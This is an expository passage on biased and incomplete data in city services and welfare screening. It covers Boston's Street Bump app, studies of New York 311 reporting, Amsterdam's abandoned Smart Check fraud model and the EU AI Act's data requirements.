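The White House's *Big Data* (2014), a report on the benefits and risks of large datasets, gives the city's account. According to the report, Boston and the developers recognised the problem before launching the app, so they gave it first to the city's road inspectors, who serve all parts of the city equally, and the public later provided additional data. The report praises this foresight, but a footnote shows that the whole passage is based on an interview with the project's former manager.

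Other sources support part of this account. Moskowitz (2012), in *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston*, reported that 25 city employees tested the app, turning it on whenever they drove. Carrera and colleagues wrote in 2013 that mainly city staff used the official iPhone version. However, they had released early Android versions in a public app store from March 2010, so inspectors were not literally the first users. One reason they give for relying on staff is that ordinary drivers would have to hear about the app and install it. City employees probably supplied most of the data, but fairness may not have been the main reason.

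It is harder to tell whether those employees covered the city evenly, because Street Bump protected drivers' privacy by uploading jolts and the length of each trip but not the route. An empty patch on the map could therefore mean that the street was smooth or that nobody had used the app there.

Street Bump could have skewed Boston's pothole repairs badly only if the city had come to depend on it. Discover's *Want the City to Fix a Crater-of-Doom Pothole?* states that the public had reported only about one in six of the potholes the city filled. Crews and contractors found most of the others.

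Better maps may not lead to fairer repairs. Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler found that rough roads were modestly more likely to be resurfaced in New York City, but roughness did not predict resurfacing in three other cities.

Data from Boston's other reporting channels give some support to Crawford's concern about technology. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, notes that requests from Jamaica Plain, a neighbourhood with younger and more educated residents than average, grew by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% across the city. It attributes this to residents who would rather use an app than phone an agency. But requests from Jamaica Plain could have started from a low level, and the growth figures don't measure how many problems each neighbourhood had.

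#### Sunken manhole covers

Street Bump also changed what the city thought was wrong with its roads. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump*, residents complained mostly about potholes, but the app found sunken manhole covers four times as often as potholes. Moskowitz gives a ratio of about eight to one. *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014), from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, puts sunken castings (manhole covers and similar metal lids) at 35% of the obstacles and potholes at 8%, which is closer to the city's figure. The city then worked with the utility companies that own the covers to fix 1,250 of the worst.

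Residents' complaints had therefore under-represented a type of problem and perhaps some groups of people. The sensor data was skewed too, because the sensors count jolts rather than damage, and Moskowitz notes that a bad manhole cover rarely harms a car as much as the worst potholes do. MPR News had described the system as filtering out manhole covers, but a filter that removed all of them would have hidden the city's most useful finding.

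The City of Boston says that fewer than 10% of detections were false positives, and the Volpe Center puts the figure at 5%. Neither figure includes the potholes the app missed. In the example above, the system would miss more than 99% of the potholes in the second neighbourhood in a given week, even with a false positive rate this low.

### Heating complaints in New York

Researchers have studied reporting more closely with data from 311, the telephone, web and app service that residents of many US cities use to report non-emergency problems. A pothole app mainly excludes people without a car or a smartphone, but anyone with a telephone can call 311. If some groups still report less, lack of access to technology cannot be the only cause.

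Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, studied heating and hot water in New York apartment buildings. They trained a model to predict whether the city would cite a building for a heating violation, using characteristics such as its age, value, boiler and type of owner. They then compared its predictions for the winter of 2016–17 with whether anyone in each building had complained. The published totals imply the following numbers of buildings.

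| | No complaint | At least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No violation predicted | 98,526 | 7,498 |
| Violation predicted | 19,317 | 14,652 |

Kontokosta and colleagues call the 19,317 buildings with a predicted violation but no complaint "under-reporting", and the 7,498 with a complaint but no predicted violation "over-reporting". The under-reporting buildings were in neighbourhoods with lower rents and incomes, more unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. The over-reporting buildings were in neighbourhoods with more white residents, more graduates and more people over 70.

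#### Older residents

The result for older people complicates the standard example, in which a city overlooks neighbourhoods with many elderly residents, but doesn't refute it. An elderly person without a smartphone might never report a pothole through an app but can still phone 311 about a cold radiator, which someone who is at home all day is likely to notice. Age may therefore lead to under-representation in one channel and over-representation in another.

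The study also does not show that older people made the complaints. It compares neighbourhoods, so the complaints from an area with many people over 70 could all have come from younger tenants.

#### How good the predictions were

The model's predictions were right only about 75% of the time. More seriously, it predicted violations in about 34,000 buildings, or 24%, while the city had cited only about 5% of buildings over the three preceding heating seasons. A likely reason is that Kontokosta and colleagues left many buildings without violations out of the training data to keep the model from predicting "no violation" every time. This tends to make a model predict too many violations, so many of the 19,317 supposedly under-reporting buildings may have been warm.

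The violations are also selective labels, because housing inspectors mostly look for heating violations where a tenant has complained. If tenants lack heat but don't complain, their building would usually appear in the training data as having no violation. A model trained on these records would underestimate heating problems in the kind of building the study was trying to find.

Building size could also distort the comparison. If every household has a 5% chance of complaining, a building with 50 flats has a 92% chance of at least one complaint, while one with five flats has a 23% chance. The model used the number of flats to predict violations, but the study then recorded only whether a building had any complaints, not how many households complained.

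The term "over-reporting" is sometimes unfair. Kontokosta and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have missed a real fault, or that the landlord may have repaired the heating before the city issued a violation, in which case the complaint worked as intended.

### Estimating reporting rates from repeat reports

Liu and colleagues use repeat reports of the same problem to tell whether an area has few problems or its residents report few of them. They don't need to predict where the problems are, because the first report shows that a problem exists. Later reports show how quickly people report it.

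The method counts the reports that arrive after the first one, until the city inspects the problem or a fixed period ends. In the simplest version, the estimated reporting rate is

reporting rate = number of repeat reports ÷ total days of observation.

Suppose residents report 100 fallen branches in each of two districts, and the city inspects each branch five days after the first report, which gives 500 days of observation per district. In that time, residents file 100 repeat reports in District A and 25 in District B. The rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per branch per day, so the first report of a fallen branch takes an average of five days in A and 20 days in B.

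The same rates can be used to estimate how many branches nobody reported. If an unreported branch disappears after ten days, perhaps because a neighbour drags it away, residents report about 86% of branches in A and 39% in B. The city's records show 100 branches in each place, but the actual totals would be roughly 116 in A and 254 in B.

#### Choosing when to start and stop counting

The count must exclude the first report, because every recorded problem has one and including it would make every district look more active than it is. The end point also matters. If the researchers stopped counting just before the second report, they would always find zero repeats, whatever the true rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the method works if the end point depends on the reporting rate only through the reports that have already arrived. The estimate therefore stays valid even if the city sends an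 inspector sooner when several people call.

Raw counts of repeat reports would be misleading. Inspected street-tree problems received an average of 1.31 reports in Queens and 1.12 in Manhattan. But people in Queens had more time to report them, since the median wait for an inspection was 5.5 days there and 2.25 days in Manhattan. The full model adjusts for this time, the type of problem, the condition of the tree and how dangerous an inspector judged it to be.

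#### Delays in New York and Chicago

The main New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020, which the researchers reduced to 81,638 distinct problems. The table gives the estimated average time before someone first reported a problem with a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
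| Roots, sewers or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported dangerous problems much sooner than hidden ones, which suggests that the method measures something real. The delay in Queens is about twice as long in every row because this version of the model assumes that the borough changes the delay by the same proportion for every type of problem. In a more detailed version, people reported problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in parts of Queens.

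Denser, richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods reported faster, but these associations are fairly weak. A share of white residents one standard deviation higher went with a reporting rate only about 6% higher. For population density, the difference was 8%. No single characteristic of this kind comes close to explaining a threefold gap. Neighbourhoods with an older population reported slightly more slowly, the opposite of what one would expect from the heating study.

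Liu and colleagues also analysed over 900,000 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments. They again found large differences between neighbourhoods, but some demographic patterns differed from those in New York. They cite research from India, where marginalised groups tend to use official channels to get public services, while dominant groups tend to rely on informal ones. A correction based on New York's reporting habits could therefore make things worse elsewhere.

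#### How well the estimates predict real delays

Storms provided a partial check on the model because the time of the damage is roughly known. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers compared the model's predicted delays with the actual time between the storm and the first report.

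Across 30 groups of problems sorted by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' predicted and actual delays was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. For individual problems it was only 0.20. The method is much better at comparing types of problem or areas than at predicting the delay for a particular problem, such as a fallen branch. The check could include only damage that someone reported within ten days, so it can't confirm the estimates for damage that nobody reported.

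#### What the repeats can't reveal

The method works best for problems in public places, where several people can independently come across the same one, such as a fallen tree. It doesn't suit bed bugs in a flat, and probably not a broken radiator, because the people affected are likely to talk to each other about who will call. The city must also record which reports are duplicates, and New York's parks department did this only for the 63% of requests that it inspected.

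Many tree problems never get a second report. For example, a resident may want a tree planted outside their house, or an official may have marked a branch as already reported. The model estimates that about 66% of the problems fall into this group and assumes the same share throughout the city. If the share were higher in Queens, the model would misclassify some of these cases as slow reporting.

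The estimates describe places better than they describe residents, because tourists and commuters can also report damaged trees. Downtown Manhattan has many such visitors, so its faster reporting may come partly from the number of people walking past rather than the habits of those who live there. However, the researchers found that neighbourhoods whose demographics predicted faster reporting also had higher voter turnout, so areas under-represented in the 311 data tend to be under-represented in elections too.

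Slow reporting only partly explains why repairs take longer on some streets. For the most dangerous tree problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was no more than two days in Manhattan and no more than 14 in Queens, including the city's own delays. In the Bronx, people reported such problems quickly but the city took a long time to fix them, so a neighbourhood can be well represented in the data and still get poor service.

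### Storms and silent neighbourhoods

Another of Crawford's examples of skewed data comes from Twitter, which was not designed for reporting problems. *Big Bias* (Allen, 2013) quotes a passage about Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in October 2012. People sent more than 20 million tweets about the storm between 27 October and 1 November, and the largest number came from Manhattan, where many people had smartphones and used Twitter. Someone using the tweets to locate the damage would have looked in the wrong places.

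Such a map would be difficult to correct with the repeat-report method, which relies on multiple reports of the same incident, such as a fallen tree, because tweets about a hurricane need not refer to any particular damage. People without power may also be unable to tweet, so the worst damage could reduce the number of messages.

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses the locations of street flooding reports to infer where floods went unreported. If nobody in an area reports a flood but people in all the surrounding areas do, the area was probably flooded too. The model estimates how likely it is that each of New York's 2,221 census tracts (areas with a few thousand residents) flooded, and how likely its residents were to report a flood.

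After Hurricane Ida in September 2021, the estimated odds of flooding for a tract with six neighbours were about 37 times as high if all six had flooded as if none had.

The model combines this with the reporting rate. Suppose a tract has a 60% chance of having flooded, based on its neighbours, but nobody there has reported a flood. If its residents usually report 80% of floods, the lack of reports lowers the chance to 23%. If they usually report 20%, the chance falls only to 55%.

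Using data from three storms, Agostini and colleagues estimated that the average flood-reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These are averages across the neighbourhoods where each group lives, so they don't show that a white resident is more likely to report a flood than a Black resident on the same street.

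#### Testing without knowing where it flooded

Nobody had a complete record of the flooding, so Agostini and colleagues tested whether the first four hours or so of reports after Ida could predict the reports of the following days. Given a tract with a later flood report and one without, the model gave the first a higher score 68% of the time. The figure was 63% and 65% for two simpler methods, and would be 50% for guessing. But a version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere also reached 68%. The test therefore supports taking under-reporting into account, but it provides little evidence for the differences between groups.

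Later reports are a poor way to check the model, because people who didn't report on the first day may not report on the third either. In simulations, where the researchers knew which tracts had flooded, the full model scored 64%, compared with 52% for the version that assumed equal reporting rates. But the simulated floods followed the full model's own assumptions, and it still ranked many tracts wrongly.

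The researchers also considered what would happen if the city sent inspectors to the 100 silent tracts with the highest estimated risk. With the full model, the residents of those tracts resembled the population of all silent tracts more closely than with the other methods, which tended to leave out non-white and less educated residents. This is reassuring only if the floods affected each group in proportion to its size. They may not have, because water collects in low-lying streets with poor drains, and the residents of those streets may not be demographically typical.

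The model is weakest when a large area files no reports. It assumes that every report is genuine and uses nearby reports to detect missing ones. If people in a dozen adjoining tracts distrust the city and report nothing, the model will wrongly infer that the weather there was dry.

### Comparing reports with inspections

Government inspections provide a more direct test. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York 311 reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspections. The reports covered 139 types of problem, but the inspections covered only five: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. The researchers excluded inspections made in response to a report. For rodents, this meant keeping only those where inspectors had visited many buildings in the same neighbourhood in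 the same week.

Predictions based only on the 311 reports had a correlation of just 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings. Adding earlier inspections raised the correlation to 0.53. For these problems, ranking a city's neighbourhoods by complaints alone would therefore be not much better than ranking them at random.

That result counts strongly against using complaints as a measure of need, but under-reporting by particular groups is only one possible explanation. Residents may complain about different things from those that inspectors check. The study also recorded only whether a neighbourhood had made any report of a given type in a given week, so one complaint counted as much as fifty. The improvement to 0.53 came mostly from the inspections, since streets that were bad last year are usually bad this year. Reports added useful information only for rodents, and only when inspections were scarce.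 Even that may not hold in other cities. Balachandar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Casey, Wilson and Yokum, which found that rodent complaints in Washington, D.C., did not accurately predict what inspectors would find.

With the inspectors' rating held constant, people were more likely to report problems in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer, more educated or whiter. This agrees with the studies of heating, trees and floods, which estimated the true number of problems in different ways. The pattern by income and race is therefore fairly well established for New York.

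Neighbourhoods with older residents reported more in this study, as in the heating study, but were slower to report problems with trees. The three studies measured different things, and an older person may be quick to call about a rat but rarely walk past a damaged tree. The results give little reason to assume that a 311 system under-represents older people in general, and a city would have to check each type of problem to find out.

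There was no inspection data for the other 134 types of problem. The model's estimates for these types depend on the assumption that people report them in roughly the same way as the average of the five inspected types, which is hard to verify. The people who complain about a neighbour's music may have little in common with those who complain about a restaurant.

### When equal treatment of complaints is unequal

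Gaps in reporting can also mislead a city that is trying to be fair. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a system for sorting New York's municipal complaints and deciding which to escalate. To check that it treats areas equally, the system divides the number of complaints escalated by the number received. Suppose two districts each have 100 serious problems, and residents report 80 in the first and 20 in the second. If the city escalates half of the complaints from each, their scores are equal, even though it has acted on 40% of the problems in the first district and only 10% in the second. The paper acknowledges that its measure inherits such gaps unless someone corrects the complaint data first.

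## Attempts to correct over- and under-representation

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair model for screening welfare applications, but abandoned it in 2023 after testing it on real applicants that year. The city's caseworkers read every new application and pass suspicious ones to investigators. The city began developing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to take over this first screening. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

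The city gave the journalists its code and documentation as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the journalists had to trust the city's figures and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

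### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

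Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to trace back to the characteristics. Anyone with a risk score above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the labels were selective. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although they normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

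#### What the city counted as fair

The city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups, so it measured the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in each group. The table compares this measure with three others for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
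| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure divided the number of wrongly flagged applicants by the size of the whole group, and on that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The figures imply that only 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, a difference the city's measure hides. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

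The last row shows the opposite pattern, with flags on Dutch applicants wrong more often. The city rejected that measure, arguing that it concerns the efficiency of the predictions rather than the burden on people.

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

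### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the skew by nationality, though not the others, by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one. (These numbers are invented, and the weights follow a common formula that may differ from the city's.)

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
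|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality made no difference, divided by the actual number. Without the weights, a model might learn to treat a characteristic common among non-Western applicants, such as several past addresses, as a warning sign merely because it is correlated with nationality. With them, the rate is 50% in both groups, so the characteristic is useful only if it predicts problems within each group.

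After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. But it had already been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew.

Flags on Dutch applicants also became more likely to be wrong, relative to flags on non-Dutch applicants. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If a city equalises the share wrongly flagged while still flagging one group more often, its flags on the other group must be wrong more often. When the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all these measures at once, but a more accurate one can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it holds that, under such conditions, reducing unfairness on one measure always increases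 it on another.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also pointed out that a model can treat migrants equally on average while flagging migrant women too often and migrant men too rarely.

#### What reweighting cannot add

Reweighting changes how much each record counts but adds no records. Suppose only two of the 100 non-Western people in the example are self-employed, and investigators found a problem with one of them. With a weight of 10 each, they count as 20 people, but the model still has only two outcomes to learn from. If investigators never checked anyone self-employed, reweighting cannot help because there are no outcomes to weight. Rolf and colleagues likewise found in experiments that extra weight helped less than collecting a better mix of data.

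Reweighting also does not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. If caseworkers mislabelled 20 of the 60 "investigation-worthy" non-Western cases, reweighting lowers the weight of the 40 correct labels just as much as that of the 20 wrong ones. If all 60 labels are correct, reweighting hides a real difference between the groups. It is impossible to determine from the training data alone which of these is true.

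### The pilot on live applications

At this stage, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. One employee checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and a third decided on the benefit. Investigations increased, but those the model prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started, and the skew reversed.

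| Process | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Not corrected |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

#### Why the results changed

A plausible explanation for the extra investigations, suggested by Lighthouse Reports, is that the threshold was too low, which would have been easy to fix. Problems were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. If half the training cases deserved an investigation but only 7% of applicants do, and the two populations are otherwise alike, an applicant with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of deserving one.

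The reversed skew is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often, but a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, because that gap was substantial.

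The staff who reviewed the flags may also have been more willing to clear people from some groups than from others. The pilot's pattern matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers, and in both cases staff decided which flags were wrong. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test, which showed the opposite pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The pilot can't show whether caseworkers would have done better in the same months. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced their screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. MIT Technology Review instead describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel, which would have made a comparison possible. Randomly assigning half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers would have given a much clearer answer.

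### The Participation Council and the decision to stop

The people Smart Check would screen had opposed it from the start. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. The council still withdrew after six months, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and the city should stop it.

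The council also argued that an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This figure understates what the model could find, because it screened for mistakes as well as fraud. But the council was right that a screening tool is harder to justify when problems are rare, because a larger share of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The same objection applies to screening by caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, accepted this and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

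Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have given its approval, because its members feared another scandal. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later said that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but the newsroom's more detailed account also gives November 2023.) The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

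### Random checks

An agency that wants labels unaffected by past suspicions can check people at random, as Rotterdam did after suspending its model. The share of problems found in a group then roughly estimates the group's true rate, as with the random tax audits in the United States.

Investigations burden the people being checked. In Amsterdam, officials can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late while the investigation is under way. Even when caseworkers choose the cases, more than half of the investigations of applications find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

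Random checks find nothing far more often than targeted ones. Smart Check's training data contained at least 1,700 cases that deserved investigation. If 7% of people deserve an investigation, Amsterdam would need about 24,000 random checks to find as many, and more than 22,000 people would go through a check that found nothing. The city had only about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. Until 2007, it visited every applicant at home, which in principle avoids selective labels entirely but puts the burden of a visit on everyone.

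Testing a model takes fewer checks than training one, but problem rates in small groups are still hard to measure. Among 1,000 people checked at random, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have about 100 members. If investigators found problems with seven of them, the group's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, which is too wide a range to show whether the rate is below average or twice the average.

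An agency can reduce the burden by giving people unequal but known chances of being checked. For example, it could check one in five high scorers and one in 100 low scorers, then count each high scorer checked five times and each low scorer checked 100 times. This weighting works because the agency knows everyone's chance of being checked and nobody's chance is zero. But the estimates for low scorers will be rough, because each low scorer checked stands for 100 people.

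Another option is to repeat Amsterdam's first test on a random sample of all applications, re-examining the paperwork with no consequences for applicants. This would spare people visits and delays, but it would miss anything that only a bank statement or an interview reveals.

### A vehicle that surveys every street

A city can collect unskewed data on potholes without investigating anybody, by sending a vehicle down every street. This avoids some of the assumptions behind the statistical corrections of 311 data. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares the two sources in Boston's Jamaica Plain, where residents had filed 187,408 reports over 14 years and a vehicle from the company Cyvl, using cameras and laser sensors, had found 4,856 defects in the road surface.

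The residents' reports and the vehicle's detections mostly covered different problems. Residents asked for 13,896 pothole repairs, reported 5,790 problems with signs, and made many complaints about parking and rubbish. About 64% of the vehicle's detections were cracks, and it also found 715 cases of weathering and 382 patches that needed assessment. Residents rarely report cracks, although engineers treat them as an early sign of worse damage. The vehicle's list of road defects leaves out the missing stop signs and blocked driveways that residents notice.

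Only 79 of a sample of 1,000 reports were within 50 metres of a detection. Some gap is to be expected, because the vehicle recorded the streets at one point in time and the city had presumably filled most of the potholes reported years earlier.

But the figure is suspiciously low. Circles with a radius of 50 metres around all the detections would have a combined area of about 38 square kilometres, more than three times that of the neighbourhood. If the detections were spread evenly, nearly every report, whatever its subject, would have one nearby. Either the detections were concentrated on a few streets, which would be odd for a survey of every street, or a match required more than being nearby.

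Data-Smart City Solutions also states that 99% of the detections had no matching report. If this figure comes from the same sample, it is mainly a result of comparing nearly 5,000 detections with only 1,000 reports. The comparison supports using both sources, but neither percentage is a good measure of how much each source misses. The comparison also covers only one neighbourhood, so it can't show whether the vehicle would make repairs fairer across Boston.

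#### When the same sensors lead to fines

A vehicle that photographs every street could also record peeling paint, overgrown gardens and illegal parking. Suppose 5% of houses in a rich district and 20% in a poor one have peeling paint, and a city uses the images to enforce its building code. Cameras that miss nothing would end uneven observation, but owners in the poor district would get four times as many fines per house and may not be able to afford repairs.

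The Jamaica Plain data concern only road surfaces, so they provide no evidence that this happens. A city could limit the risk by deleting images of private property or by using them only to offer help with repairs.

### The risks of collecting data on small groups

Collecting more data can burden the people it is meant to help. Madaio and colleagues ask teams that oversample small groups to consider whether people might feel undue pressure to provide data, and to set up procedures for meaningful consent. Suppose a city of 100,000 has a minority of 1,000, and researchers want to recruit 500 people from the minority and 500 from everyone else. They would need half of the minority but only about 0.5% of the others, so a member of the minority would be roughly 100 times as likely to be recruited.

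In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine the risks of recording characteristics such as race, gender or sexuality to test whether a system is fair. They note that researchers have repeatedly found institutions making disadvantaged communities "hypervisible" through invasive data collection, often justified as a way to improve services. People may respond by withholding information. For example, far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

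The data can also be reused for another purpose. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Demographic records can do more serious harm if a government uses them to find people to detain or deport.

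How an organisation obtains the data changes the risks. Asking people directly gives them the most control and probably produces the most accurate answers, but many will not reply. Guessing from names and addresses fills the gaps, but it is done without people's knowledge and produces more mistakes. It can also hide small groups. A common US method uses the census's broad categories, so it cannot distinguish between the many Asian American and Pacific Islander communities. Even an accurate answer may not suit the purpose, because a caseworker may discriminate based on how they perceive someone's race, which may differ from how that person describes it.

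Andrus and Villeneuve do not conclude that organisations should stop collecting such data. They point out that missing racial data in the United States obscured how badly COVID-19 was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. They collect examples and arguments but do not measure how often each harm occurs, so their paper can't show whether a particular audit is worth the risk. The risk depends partly on how the audit is designed. A statistics office that releases only totals, as in the Dutch student-grant case, exposes people much less than an agency that adds ethnicity to every file.

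### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets standards for the data used to train and test AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, these requirements cover only the test data.

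The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". On a natural reading, Smart Check's training data would have needed to represent welfare applicants rather than people caseworkers already suspected. A developer could argue that a random sample would contain too few problem cases, so a regulator would have to decide how much correction is enough.

#### Using sensitive data to correct bias

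European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, which makes some biases hard to detect. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally contained an exception to these restrictions for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems.

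The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this limit in January 2026. An organisation must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
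- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing would seem to stop an agency from giving such data to journalists or outside auditors. Amsterdam ran the tests itself and released only totals, which would fit the rule better. The requirement to try other data first could also rule out collecting individuals' ethnicity if totals from a statistics office would reveal the same bias.

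The exception permits organisations to use data, but an agency that has never recorded ethnicity still has to obtain that data. Article 4a also doesn't require the organisations newly covered by the exception to look for bias.

#### Whether welfare systems are covered, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for fraud investigation. The Commission considers it high-risk even if a person then decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because the flag can lead to more scrutiny, delay or refusal. Smart Check fits this description almost exactly. However, the example is from draft guidelines, which set out the Commission's interpretation and may change.

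A hand-written points system such as the Dutch student-grant profile may fall outside the Act, because software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under it. A system that ranks streets for repair would probably fall outside this category too, because it does not assess anyone's eligibility for a benefit.

The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only if they are later substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency that introduces a model before December 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it until August 2030 without meeting the data rules.

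### Whether to build such systems at all

All these remedies are based on the assumption that the system should exist. Under the checklist by Madaio and colleagues, teams should question this assumption at the start, find out whether the people affected would rather not have the system, and consider abandoning it if they cannot reduce the harm. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council about its system and continued with it after the council said no.

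De Zwart's objection would remain even if the pilot had gone well. He considers what citizens will do fundamentally unpredictable, and questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge it. The objection is weaker for Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications already submitted, than for a prediction of future conduct. But people still came under suspicion because of what others with similar records had done, and equal error rates would not change that.

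Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness belongs to the whole process by which an institution makes decisions, including its staff, its rules and the chance to appeal. An algorithm can treat groups equally while the process remains unjust, for instance if people accused of fraud cannot challenge the evidence. It can also change outcomes in ways that no test of the algorithm would reveal. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in predominantly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

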